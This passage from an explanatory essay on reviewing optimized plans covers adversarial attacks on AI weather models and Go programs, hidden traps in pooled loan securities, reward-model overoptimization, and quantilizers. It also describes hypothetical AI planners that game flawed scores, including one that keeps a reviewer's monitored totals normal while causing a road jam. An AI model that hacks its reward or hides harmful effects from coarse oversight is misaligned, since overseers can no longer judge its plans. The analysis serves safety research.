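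The changes had to average zero and could increase the normal error in the data by at most 0.25%. This still allows changes about 7% as large as the normal error, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

Imgrund and colleagues selected 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centers, and a random date in 2022 for each. The table shows the results.

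| Target of the attack | Extra noise needed to predict an extreme event | Average change with 0.25% extra noise | Chance of detecting an attack just strong enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s faster | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C warmer | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | below 0.05% | 221 mm more | 0.20% |

The detection figures are for a defender who knows exactly how noisy the data normally are, so a real defender would probably do worse. In another test, Imgrund and colleagues altered the data from before Hurricane Katrina in 2005 so that the forecast no longer showed the storm hitting New Orleans.

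They report average effects for the invented storms and heat waves, but no success rate for individual places. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, report such a rate for the opposite task, using the same attack to remove extreme rain from a forecast. They tested it on all 219 events in the 2022 data that met their definition of extreme rain. The attack brought the rain below the threshold at essentially every affected grid point (a success rate of 1.000) and reduced rainfall in the target areas by 95% on average.

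Random noise has much less effect. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, cite tests of another AI model, FourCastNet, in which random changes to the starting conditions barely changed the average forecast. They then calculated changes that made the model's next-day forecast look more like a chosen weather pattern, taken from four days later, than like the correct result. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because their first attack had no limit on the size of the changes and averaging hides differences between individual forecasts. But an attack that changed only the temperature data also distorted the forecast substantially.

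Nearly all small errors in the data are harmless, but an attacker would choose the harmful ones. Forecasters who saw only the random tests might reasonably conclude that small errors don't matter.

A successful attack on a forecast doesn't show that making the same changes to the real atmosphere would change the weather. Ueyama and colleagues found that the attack on GenCast made the largest changes high in the atmosphere, although extreme rain forms mainly at lower levels. In some cases, the predicted rain vanished without appearing anywhere nearby. When they applied the same changes to another AI model, GraphCast, the predicted rain decreased in examples from India and Brazil but not enough in one from Japan. This suggests the attack partly exploits mistakes GenCast has learned.

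They also developed a method that keeps the altered weather closer to patterns that are realistic according to GenCast. Depending on its strength, this method reduced the predicted rain by 31% to 85% and moved some of it to neighboring areas, as one would expect in a real atmosphere. They haven't tested either method in a physics-based model.

The attacks on forecasts work without repeated measurement because the attacker has an exact copy of the forecasting model. GenCast's developers have published the model, so anyone can run it as often as they like and calculate how each change to the input affects the forecast. The attacker in this study could also edit the assembled weather data directly, but a real attacker would have to tamper with the original observations and keep doing so as forecasters issued new predictions. If the model were secret, the attacker would have to guess, and Imgrund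 and colleagues estimate that 1,000 test queries to a system that makes one prediction every 12 hours would take about 500 days.

### When chaos protects a prediction

Chaos amplifies a deliberate push and an unmeasured disturbance at about the same rate. Suppose small differences grow by a factor g each day. After t days, a push of size p has an effect of about pgᵗ, and a disturbance of size s has an effect of about sgᵗ. Their ratio is still p/s. If the push is smaller than the unmeasured disturbances, the planner gains nothing by waiting for chaos to amplify it.

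If the planner instead measures the system every τ days with an error of m, its uncertainty grows only to about mg^τ before the next measurement, so it needs pushes of only about that size. For example, if differences double every day and the planner measures daily to within 1% of the system's normal range, pushes of about 2% of that range can keep the system on course. If the planner stopped measuring, the remaining error would grow to the size of that range within about a week. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem describes the same advantage in bits of information.

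Chaos therefore protects a coarse prediction against an open-loop plan whose effects must pass through a long chaotic process with unmeasured noise. Suppose a plan calls for releasing dust into the atmosphere next month. The planner can't use the exact pattern of release to choose which city a storm hits six weeks later. It could still change the average temperature by releasing a great deal of dust, but a release that large, like the piston, would probably appear in the outline.

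Chaos gives much less protection against a plan that includes good sensors and frequent adjustments, because each measurement removes part of the noise that would have hidden the planner's pushes. The outline may state only that the operators will monitor conditions and respond. A reviewer can't check the responses in advance, because the planner won't choose them until the measurements arrive.

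## When a reviewer cannot tell a chosen configuration from a random one

The reviewer at the van depot misses the jam at 10:17 because the sheet shows only hourly totals. With the full schedule, a program could easily find the jam by counting the vans in each minute. Some chosen arrangements may be much harder to recognize, even for a reviewer who has every detail. The clearest example comes from finance, where the coarse prediction is that a large, varied pool of loans will behave like its average.

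### Why buyers trust a pool

Sellers often know more than buyers about what they are selling. Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000 and one car in five is a worthless "lemon". A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800, and an owner who knows that a car works may refuse that price. Good cars then sell only if their owners value them at least $200 less than buyers do. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, and *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) calls this $200 gap the lemon cost.

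Banks that sell loans have the same problem, and pooling helps to solve it. A shorter article of the same title gives the example of a bank with 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million that comes in, called the senior tranche, and keeps the rest. This kind of security is a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. If each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, independently of the others, the buyer gets the full $80 million unless more than 20 default, which has a probability below one in 1,000.

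Now suppose the default rate is really 15% and only the bank knows this. The mortgages are worth $5 million less on average, but the senior tranche is worth only about $150,000 less. (The article puts the chance of full payment in this case at 99.9%, but the binomial formula gives about 93%.) Peter DeMarzo proved in 2005 that selling the senior tranche of a single large pool can nearly eliminate the lemon cost.

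Arora and colleagues consider a bank that has too many loans for one pool, so it must divide them among many pools and decide which loans go together.

### Packing the lemons

In their model, the bank sorts its loans into classes, such as loans in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. In most classes, each loan has a 50% chance of defaulting, which is unrealistically high but keeps the mathematics simple. In the lemon classes, every loan defaults. Buyers know roughly how many lemon classes to expect, but only the bank knows which ones they are. Each security pays a fixed sum if the number of defaults in its pool stays below a threshold, and nothing otherwise.

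*Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a bank that makes 1,000 securities from 1,000 classes of loans. Suppose each security contains 100 loans of $1,000, all from different classes, and pays $35,000 if at most 65 default. Suppose also that 60 of the classes are lemons. If the bank distributes the loans at random, each security gets about six lemon loans. The bank could instead put 40 lemon loans into each of 150 securities and none into the other 850.

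| Arrangement | Securities expected to pay nothing | Expected total payment to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| No lemon classes | 1 | $34.97 million |
| 60 lemon classes, spread at random | 6 | $34.79 million |
| 60 lemon classes, packed into 150 securities | 132 | $30.37 million |

Packing the lemons into what Arora and colleagues call a booby trap costs the buyers about $4.4 million. Compared with buying from a bank that has no lemons, they lose $4.6 million, although the lemon loans are worth only $3 million less than ordinary ones. The buyers can lose more than that $3 million because a security with 66 defaults pays them nothing, and the bank keeps the money from the 34 loans that were repaid.

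Buyers see the same summary figures whether the bank concentrates the lemons in some securities or spreads them out. In both cases, each security holds 100 loans from 100 different classes, each class supplies 100 loans, and the expected default rate over all the loans is 53%.

A fairly small share of lemons can make a security fail. The number of defaults among D ordinary loans typically varies by about √D/2 around its average, so a few times √D lemons will push the number of defaults over the threshold. The 2009 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* compares this to an election with n voters, where about √n people who all vote the same way have a good chance of swinging the result. In one of the paper's proofs, a security without lemons fails about 0.2% of the time and a security with 6√D lemons fails about 99.8% of the time. In a pool of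 10,000 loans, 6√D is 600 lemons, or 6% of the pool.

### Looking for the trap

A buyer who knew the lemon classes could count them in each security. A buyer who doesn't know them could, in principle, test every possible set of 60 classes to see whether some group of securities contains far too many of them. Finding such a trap would be strong evidence of tampering, because Arora and colleagues prove that large traps almost never arise by chance. In the example, packing takes well over 10,000 bits of selection, compared with 30 for the road jam. But there are about 10⁹⁷ sets of 60 classes, too many for any computer to test.

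One of the faster methods would catch this bank. Two securities that the bank filled at random share about ten classes, give or take three, while two of the packed securities share about 30. A program that compared all 500,000 pairs would quickly find the packed securities.

A bank can hide a trap better if it has more lemon classes to draw on. If each packed security contains d lemons from n lemon classes, two packed securities share about d²/n of those classes. With N classes in total, the number of shared classes varies by about D/√N by chance. The bank needs d to be only a few times √D, so d²/n is a modest multiple of D/n. The extra overlap is therefore hard to distinguish from chance variation once n is many times larger than √N. In the example, there are 60 lemon classes, only about twice √N, which is about 32.

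Computer scientists draw such an arrangement as a graph with a dot for each class, a dot for each security, and a line wherever a security contains a loan from a class. A booby trap is then a dense subgraph, a group of classes and securities with unusually many lines between them. The planted dense subgraph problem is to tell a graph with a hidden trap from a purely random one. In the random graph, each security contains loans from D classes chosen at random. To plant a trap, somebody secretly picks a group of classes and a group of securities. For each of those securities, d of the D classes come from the secret group and the rest are chosen at random.

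Arora and colleagues assume that for a certain range of sizes, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size. They work out where several known methods fail, such as comparing pairs, counting short loops in the graph and the more powerful semidefinite programming, and they keep their traps within that range. If the assumption is true, a bank can publish the contents of every security and still plant a trap that no buyer can detect with a real computer.

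How much buyers lose depends on the type of security. With all-or-nothing payments, a hidden trap can cost them more than the lemons are worth. With an ordinary senior tranche, the loss can't exceed the lemons' value, because each extra default takes away at most the value of one loan. But packing the lemons together still costs buyers much more than pooling them at random. The worst case is an all-or-nothing CDO-squared, whose pool consists of other CDOs. A trap can wipe out nearly all of the security's expected payment, while the same lemons would cost buyers almost nothing if the bank spread them at random.

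So premise 4 may still hold even when every detail of a plan is published, but only if the harmful pattern is also hard to search for. A program can easily find a jam in a complete van schedule because it has only 1,000 minutes to check and has been given a definition of a jam.

### Proof after the losses

Buyers learn more when the loans mature. In the simple model, they can then identify the lemon classes, because every loan in them has defaulted. Arora and colleagues change the model so that each class has its own default rate. Rates for ordinary classes are spread evenly between 20% and 80%, and rates for lemon classes between 50% and 80%. Lemon loans default 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for ordinary loans, so packing is still worthwhile. But half the ordinary classes also have rates above 50%, and their records look like those of lemons.

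The pattern of failures could also expose the bank. In the example, nearly all of the 132 failed securities belong to the trap. To avoid this, the bank must set the threshold low enough that many untampered securities fail too. Arora and colleagues show, for a slightly different kind of random graph, that with such a threshold the trap is still hard to find after the losses if a related search problem is hard. In that version, a statistical test can show that somebody tampered with the securities, but buyers may be unable to work out which ones. Their slides, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, conclude that a buyer seems to have no way to prove the cheating in court.

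Honest banks suffer too, because they have no known way to prove that their securities are free of traps. Buyers who understand the problem will pay every bank as if it had planted a trap. In an example from Arora and colleagues, a tenth of a bank's classes are lemons, and the bank values a dollar of future loan payments at 90 cents today, so it would rather sell. The table shows how much worse off the bank is because buyers don't know what it knows, as a share of what the loans would be worth without any lemons.

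| What the bank sells | Loss to the bank |
|---|---|
| The loans themselves | 6.2% |
| The senior tranche of one pool | 1.0% |
| Many securities, to buyers who can rule out a trap | 2.3% |
| Many securities, to buyers who cannot | 8.5% |

If the bank sold nothing, it would lose 9%. The exact figures depend on values chosen for illustration, but the example shows that distrust can cancel the whole benefit of pooling. A reviewer who can't rule out a trap in a plan must similarly choose between sometimes approving a harmful plan and rejecting many good ones.

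### How much the result proves

Nobody has proved that the planted dense subgraph problem is hard. The *Technical Perspective* published alongside the shorter article notes that assuming it is hard is less standard than assuming that P does not equal NP, and that the assumption could be false. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* (2009) provides code for generating graphs with 1,000 classes and 1,000 securities, invites readers to find the hidden group, and warns that a clever algorithm could refute the assumption at any time. In the assumption's favor, computer scientists had already studied the problem, and Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson had based an encryption system partly on a version of it.

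The theorems also describe what happens as the numbers of classes and securities grow very large. A commenter on CITP's post objects that real portfolios may be small enough for a buyer to solve the problem, or at least estimate the price well enough. Boaz Barak, one of the paper's authors, concedes that they didn't thoroughly study actual derivatives. He adds that in practice buyers simulate random defaults instead of running the best algorithms, and those simulations would miss a planted trap. A bank could therefore have fooled buyers without relying on a hard problem.

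None of this is evidence that banks planted such traps. Zuckerman (2019), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, writes that sellers appear to have packed lemons into their CDOs before the 2008 crisis, but cites only Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short*. The shorter article mentions a derivative called Abacus, whose buyers lost almost $1 billion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had selected particularly bad mortgages with the help of an investor who was betting against them. If so, somebody had a motive to choose an atypical pool, but the buyers lacked information about the selection, not computing power. Arora and colleagues warn that historical data may be unable to confirm their theory.

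Another objection is that a bank that cheats will lose its reputation. In their slides, Arora and colleagues accept that reputation could in principle solve any lemon problem. They then quote Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, who admitted in 2008 that he had been wrong to expect banks to protect their own shareholders out of self-interest.

### Taking the choice away from the bank

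The bank profits from knowing which classes are lemons only because it also decides which securities they go into. Suppose it must first publish a numbered list of its classes, and a public authority then draws lots to assign them to securities. Whether class 17 is a lemon then has no effect on where it ends up. In the example, buyers can then expect about six failures instead of 132, without having to search for anything.

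Arora and colleagues briefly suggest using random numbers from a trusted public authority. They note, however, that real pools have to meet various other constraints, so a trap might exist without the seller's knowledge. This is also a problem for their other suggestion, a large fine for any seller whose securities turn out to contain a trap, because a buyer could search for an accidental trap just to collect the fine.

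The draw also has to be outside the bank's control. Zuckerman considers a seller that generates its own random numbers by scrambling the current time. The seller could try many different times and keep the most profitable result. This is best-of-n selection, so even a million tries would add only about 20 bits. But the seller could also renumber its classes after seeing the draw, and there are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to number 1,000 classes.

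Zuckerman's own remedy is a fixed pattern with no dense subgraph, so it needs no lottery. A regulator can require every seller to use the pattern, or a seller can adopt it voluntarily to attract buyers. Mathematicians can construct graphs, called expanders, that provably have no dense subgraphs, even though checking an arbitrary graph for them may be impossible in practice. In Zuckerman's patterns, any small group of classes is spread over nearly as many securities as possible, so few securities can contain more than one lemon. The bank therefore gains very little by choosing where to put its lemons. Buyers still bear the loss that randomly placed lemons would cause. The proof also requires that the lemon classes supply fewer loans in total than there are securities, so it would not cover the example above, with its 6,000 lemon loans and 1,000 securities.

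Another approach is to change the payment rule to a tree of majorities, which Arora and colleagues propose in the 2009 version of their paper. The tree puts loans in groups of three, and a group counts as a default if at least two of its loans default. It then combines the groups in threes under the same rule until one result remains. In a pool of 2,187 loans, 47 lemons would raise the chance of a default from 50% to about 84% under a simple majority vote, but to at most 68% with the tree. The bank would have to put in more lemons, which would let buyers find the trap once the loans matured. Arora and colleagues describe these designs as very preliminary.

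### Value-at-risk limits

A summary can also leave out the most important losses, and then a planner can conceal them without relying on a hard search problem. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio has at most a small stated chance, such as 1%, of exceeding. Banks and regulators often cap it. In 2001 the economists Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro showed that a trader who optimizes under such a cap can have larger losses in the worst states of the market than a trader with no cap.

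Suppose a trader has $100 and can buy contracts that each pay $1 in one state of the market and nothing otherwise. Contracts that pay in bad times are expensive for their odds because many people want protection. The trader has logarithmic utility, so losing half the money hurts as much as doubling it helps. The cap allows at most a 1% chance of losing more than $10. The last two columns show how much the trader chooses to have in each state.

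| State of the market | Probability | Price of a $1 contract | Money with no cap | Money with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | $0.57 | $140 | $114 |
| Bad | 19% | $0.38 | $50 | $90 |
| Disaster | 1% | $0.05 | $20 | $16 |

The cap forces the trader to have at least $90 in the bad state. Paying for this leaves less money for the other two states. The cap does not cover the disaster, because its probability is only 1%, and protection against it costs five times its odds. So the trader also cuts back on that protection, and the loss in a disaster grows from $80 to $84.

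The trader doesn't want a disaster and hasn't hidden anything. The risk report correctly gives a 1% chance of losing more than $10, and a supervisor who asked about losses in the worst 1% of cases could easily calculate them. Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of losses instead, so that larger losses would count for more.

An AI trader rewarded for returns and constrained only by this cap would have the same incentive. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, who study AI in finance, list misaligned objectives and malicious use among the ways AI could undermine financial stability.

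### The Lucas critique

Coarse predictions in economics can also fail when nobody has picked a rare state. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments can't safely use past statistical patterns to predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their behavior in response to it. Under this argument, known as the Lucas critique, the reference distribution itself changes, so states that were typical before the policy no longer are.

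In the loan example, suppose banks learn that they can easily sell their loans, so they stop checking borrowers carefully, and the default rate in every class rises from 50% to 53%. Buyers who still assume 50% expect about one security in 1,000 to fail, but about six in 1,000 do. They can correct their forecast by measuring the default rate again. If the bank has instead packed 60 lemon classes into 150 securities, the overall default rate is also 53%. Buyers who measure it and assume that the defaults are spread at random will expect about six failures in 1,000, but there will be about 132.

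## Whether AI planners would choose atypical configurations

A bank can make money by packing its lemons together. Premise 5 depends on an AI planner also having a reason to pick an atypical configuration, and being able to pick one doesn't guarantee that. A planner that could jam the depot's road at 10:17 might gain nothing from a jam. So we need to know what the planner is trying to achieve and which outcomes its objective leaves out.

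### Three planners at the depot

Suppose the jam serves the planner's goal. Its training may have given it a goal that its developers never intended, or someone may have told it to disrupt deliveries. It schedules the 10:17 jam without changing the hourly total of 600. If the reviewer starts checking another total, the planner has a reason to keep that one normal too.

Suppose another planner's only goal is to cut wage costs. A shuttle bus brings 50 drivers to the depot every five minutes, and the planner's score counts each driver's paid time from the bus's arrival until the van passes the gate. If ten vans leave per minute, drivers wait two minutes on average, which adds up to about 333 paid hours a day. The planner can cut the waiting time to zero by sending each busload out in the minute it arrives. The hourly total is still 600 vans, but the road jams 200 times a day.

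The planner could prevent every one of these jams by holding 11 of the 50 drivers for one minute. It doesn't, because that would add about 37 paid hours a day, and its score leaves out everything that happens past the gate. If the score also included the time drivers spend on the access road, a delay of 15 seconds per van would be enough to make the staggered schedule cheaper.

A planner could also make detailed choices that have nothing to do with traffic. For example, it might match drivers to vans so that as many drivers as possible know their routes, then send the vans out in order of number plate, ten a minute. Choosing one way to match 10,000 drivers to 10,000 vans takes about 118,000 bits of selection, but as with the clerk's alphabetical list, none of that selection helps to jam the road.

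The reviewer's sheet can look the same in all three cases. The argument against coarse review applies to the planner whose objective is a jam and the one that minimizes wages, because an atypical schedule helps each meet its objective. It barely applies to the planner that matches drivers to vans.

A planner can be indifferent to traffic and still cause jams, as the wage planner does. A harmless planner's choices must also be unrelated to whatever causes jams. If the planner that matches drivers to vans began to honor customers' requested delivery times, and hundreds of shops wanted deliveries soon after opening, the vans would bunch again. So a reviewer who is satisfied that a planner isn't trying to cause harm still needs to know what its objective rewards.

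### Go programs that lose to weak players

The wage planner finds its jam easily. In harder cases, an optimizer would have to discover rare inputs on which a usually reliable evaluation fails. A well-known example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. This program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network responded to any position, but could not see inside it.

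An attacking program trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. The attacker lures KataGo into letting it capture a large group of stones that forms a ring. It loses to amateurs, so it isn't a stronger player than KataGo. KataGo learned from games against itself and has excellent judgment in nearly all the positions that such games produce, but the attacker steers the game toward the rare positions that KataGo misjudges.

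KataGo's developer responded by adding hand-built ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first of their own defenses, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then looked for attackers that could beat each defended program.

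| Defense | Positions the defender examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped somewhat. The newly trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Defenders also quickly learned to beat any attacker they had already played. But finding the attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. People can easily defend against all of these variations, but each one seemed to be a new problem for the program. Tseng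 and colleagues think training on a much larger collection of attacks might still produce a robust Go program.

### Optimizing against a reward model

The Go attackers trained specifically to beat one opponent. Developers who train a language model to score well on a reward model want good answers, so when the training goes wrong, their situation is closer to that of the depot with the wage planner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured how this happens. The study used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and optimized language models against imperfect substitutes for the gold model. As the optimization continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

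For reinforcement learning, they found that the gain in the gold score follows

d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and α and β are constants that depend on the substitute reward model. By setting the derivative to zero, we find that the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It is back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e times as far. If the formula still holds there, about 7.4 times the best amount of selection pressure wipes out the whole improvement. In these experiments, the usual penalty on KL divergence did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

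*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model. It measured performance by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Discouraging the model from writing longer answers did not stop that rate from declining.

Best-of-n selection has the same weakness when the reward model is flawed. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studied a variant that draws one of the n drafts at random, with better odds for higher-scoring drafts. The variant reduced the damage, especially when the reward model was poor.

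Research published in 2026 still treats the problem as open. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the same rise and fall and asks how much KL divergence developers should allow, given how many human comparisons they have collected. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends both improving the reward model and limiting optimization, because weaker optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward model and a better reward model can still fail under excessive optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a reward model must be reliable wherever the optimizer will search, and accuracy on answers that people have already rated doesn't guarantee that.

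*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) is closer to planning because it concerns errors in a planner's model of the world. It calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy, or way of acting, above another that would do better in the real environment. For example, a traffic model in which roads never jam is exploitable because it ranks sending out whole busloads above staggering them. The paper proves that exploitable errors are essentially unavoidable when the planner can choose from a large set of policies. It also defines a weaker form of exploitation and derives a limit on how far ahead a planner can look while avoiding it.

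Most of this evidence concerns learned evaluators, so it is weaker evidence about plans that people carry out in the world. A neural network can misjudge a position for reasons that have nothing to do with the game, and an attacker can easily query it millions of times, far more often than a planner could test plans on real roads. The same caution applies to the attacks on AI weather models. However, an AI planner usually relies on a learned evaluator to compare drafts, and the results for reward models suggest that heavy optimization will draw it toward drafts that its evaluator overrates. Some of those plans will fail when people carry them out, which the reviewer will not have predicted either.

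### Inconsistent errors

A planner may have to make a long series of decisions to reach an atypical outcome. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that AI models' errors on long tasks tend to be inconsistent.

In most experiments, the researchers gave each model the same task at least 30 times. They divided its error into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. Suppose a model's estimates are 3 too high on average and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 4. The mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, of which variance contributes 16. The researchers call variance's share of the error, here 64%, error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, their main measure uses a similar split based on KL divergence.

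In summer 2025, the researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the pattern was not only due to hard questions taking longer.

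The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. In an artificial task where models learned to imitate an optimizer one step at a time, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

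If AI planners act inconsistently, they will often fail to produce an atypical configuration that takes hundreds of separate decisions. Suppose a planner needs at least 40 vans to leave at 10:17 but gives each van the right minute only 90% of the time. If it schedules 40 vans, all of them will leave in that minute in about 1.5% of attempts. If it schedules 50, at least 40 will do so about 99% of the time. The planner could also write a short program to fill in the whole schedule, leaving few chances for error. Inconsistency is therefore an obstacle to configurations that fail if any decision is wrong, but a much smaller one when the planner can build in a margin.

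Averaging several attempts also helps the planner. In one experiment, averaging more answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to their number but left the bias unchanged. The researchers point out that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, because they can't be undone. But a planner can redraft a schedule as often as needed before any van leaves.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure of incoherence covers only the mix of errors, not their number. A nearly perfect model whose few mistakes are random would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. It also argues that consistency held steady or improved with model size in most of the experiments, and that the study ignores models that deliberately deceive. One of the study's researchers replied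 that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing, which the researchers have since revised, had overstated the implications. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments can't establish the conclusion because a plausible explanation independent of the models would fit the results equally well.

The measure also requires a definite right answer, so we can learn little from it about hidden goals. The result can depend on what we score. Suppose we ask a planner for 30 schedules, and each one jams the road at a different minute. The planner looks inconsistent if we score the minute of the jam, but it makes the same error every time if we score whether the road jams.

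The wage planner would show the same steady bias, because its objective favors the jam on every attempt. Hägele and colleagues believe that their own tasks had no serious flaw like this, but they worry that the bias from a flawed objective would dominate as models improve and their other errors disappear. Their revised summary therefore recommends paying relatively more attention to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the developers did not intend. So the study is mainly evidence against the possibility of a planner whose objective is a jam, and much weaker evidence against one that causes a jam by saving wages.

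### Must safety withstand a search when nobody is attacking?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether a safety property has to withstand a deliberate search for its weak points when no outsider is trying to trick the system, as is the case with the depot's wage planner.

Those who expect AI planners to choose atypical configurations argue that the planner's own search pushes it toward them. A planner that generates many plans and keeps the one with the highest score will favor any plan that the score overrates. This doesn't require hostility, just as players who discover that a tabletop game's rules allow an absurdly powerful weapon are not enemies of the person who wrote the rules. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a function can judge nearly all natural inputs correctly and still be unsafe as the guide for an enormous search through unnatural ones.

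The other side replies that competent agents don't plan this way. People mostly build on methods that have worked before, and they avoid methods they know would mislead them, such as paying someone to write the most convincing plan possible. On this view, an AI that has learned to want diamonds would study geology or visit jewelers. It would not look for a fake that it would mistake for a diamond, because its training never rewarded that kind of thinking. One defender offers to bet that if a program that generates realistic faces makes 10,000 images and a flawed face detector picks the five it scores highest, all five will be faces. The limit on best-of-n selection makes this plausible, since choosing from 10,000 images can make a freak image at most 10,000 times as likely as in a single draw.

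Critics respond that an agent that values fakes as much as real diamonds has no reason to avoid the fakes, and a clever one will notice that fakes are easier to make. Training may discourage agents from exploiting the loopholes they encounter, but a new environment can contain others.

Whether a planner chooses an atypical configuration depends largely on how it comes up with plans. A planner that sticks to familiar methods is unlikely to find anything as strange as the ring attack in Go. But it could easily try to save wages by sending drivers out as soon as they arrive, which would jam the depot's road. That idea is among the first anyone would try, so the planner could find it without looking for a flaw in its score.

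Researchers also disagree about whether better training can remove the weak points. In 2018, Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by the usual methods would keep flaws that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no realistic amount of extra computing would remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that training on deliberately difficult examples would probably work for image classifiers, given a large enough network and enough data.

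*Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo as some support for Christiano. They trained image classifiers to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to pictures, then searched for larger changes that would still fool them. These larger changes also altered what people saw in the pictures, while random changes of the same size did not. The classifiers had apparently come to judge pictures more as people do. The Go results are evidence against his view, since three defenses failed in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

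One commenter on the essay objects that this kind of training needs both a limit on what the attacker may do and the correct answer for each example. Image researchers can limit how much a picture changes and assume that the correct label stays the same. The same assumption isn't safe for plans, because a schedule that moves 30 of 10,000 vans by a few minutes may jam the road.

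## How a reviewer can limit or undo the selection

A reviewer who can't read every detail of a plan can still control how the planner chooses those details, or what happens to them after approval. The depot could do this in several ways without anyone studying 10,000 departure times. Each has a drawback, because the freedom that lets a planner hide a jam at 10:17 also lets it save wages or deliver on time.

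### Choosing at random from the best plans

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an AI design called a quantilizer. It needs a trusted distribution over plans, such as the plans that people would ordinarily write. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q, instead of taking the top one. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1%.

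A q-quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The expected value of any non-negative cost therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/q, even if the designers don't know what the cost is. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's results, gives the example of a 0.01-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution.

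Suppose people's ordinary plans cause some disaster one time in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer then causes it at most one time in 10,000. If ordinary plans cause it one time in 1,000, the limit is one in ten, which is hardly any protection. A quantilizer can reach this limit. Suppose one human schedule in 1,000 sends out each busload of drivers as soon as it arrives, which saves wages but jams the road. If the quantilizer ranks schedules by wage cost, all these schedules fall in the best 1% and make up a tenth of it.

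No other policy achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on costs. To prove this, suppose the expected cost must never exceed 1/q times its ordinary value, whatever the cost is. The cost could be a dollar for one particular plan and nothing for any other. The expected cost in dollars then equals that plan's probability, so the planner can't make the plan more than 1/q times as likely as before. The same is true of every plan.

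A planner under this cap gets the highest expected score by giving the best plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The plans it has used by then make up exactly the best fraction q, so the planner is a quantilizer. Any policy with a lower expected score gives some probability to a worse plan while a better one is still below the cap.

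For the vans, the lottery could serve as the trusted distribution. It has about a 7 in 10 billion chance of producing a jam, so a 0.01-quantilizer would have at most about a 7 in 100 million chance, even if its score rewarded jams. The quantilizer applies only about 6.6 bits of selection, and a jam takes about 30. This limit also restricts useful selection. If the quantilizer tried to send out more vans in the first half of the day, the average share leaving then would rise from 50% to only about 51.3%.

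### Hidden costs and hidden benefits

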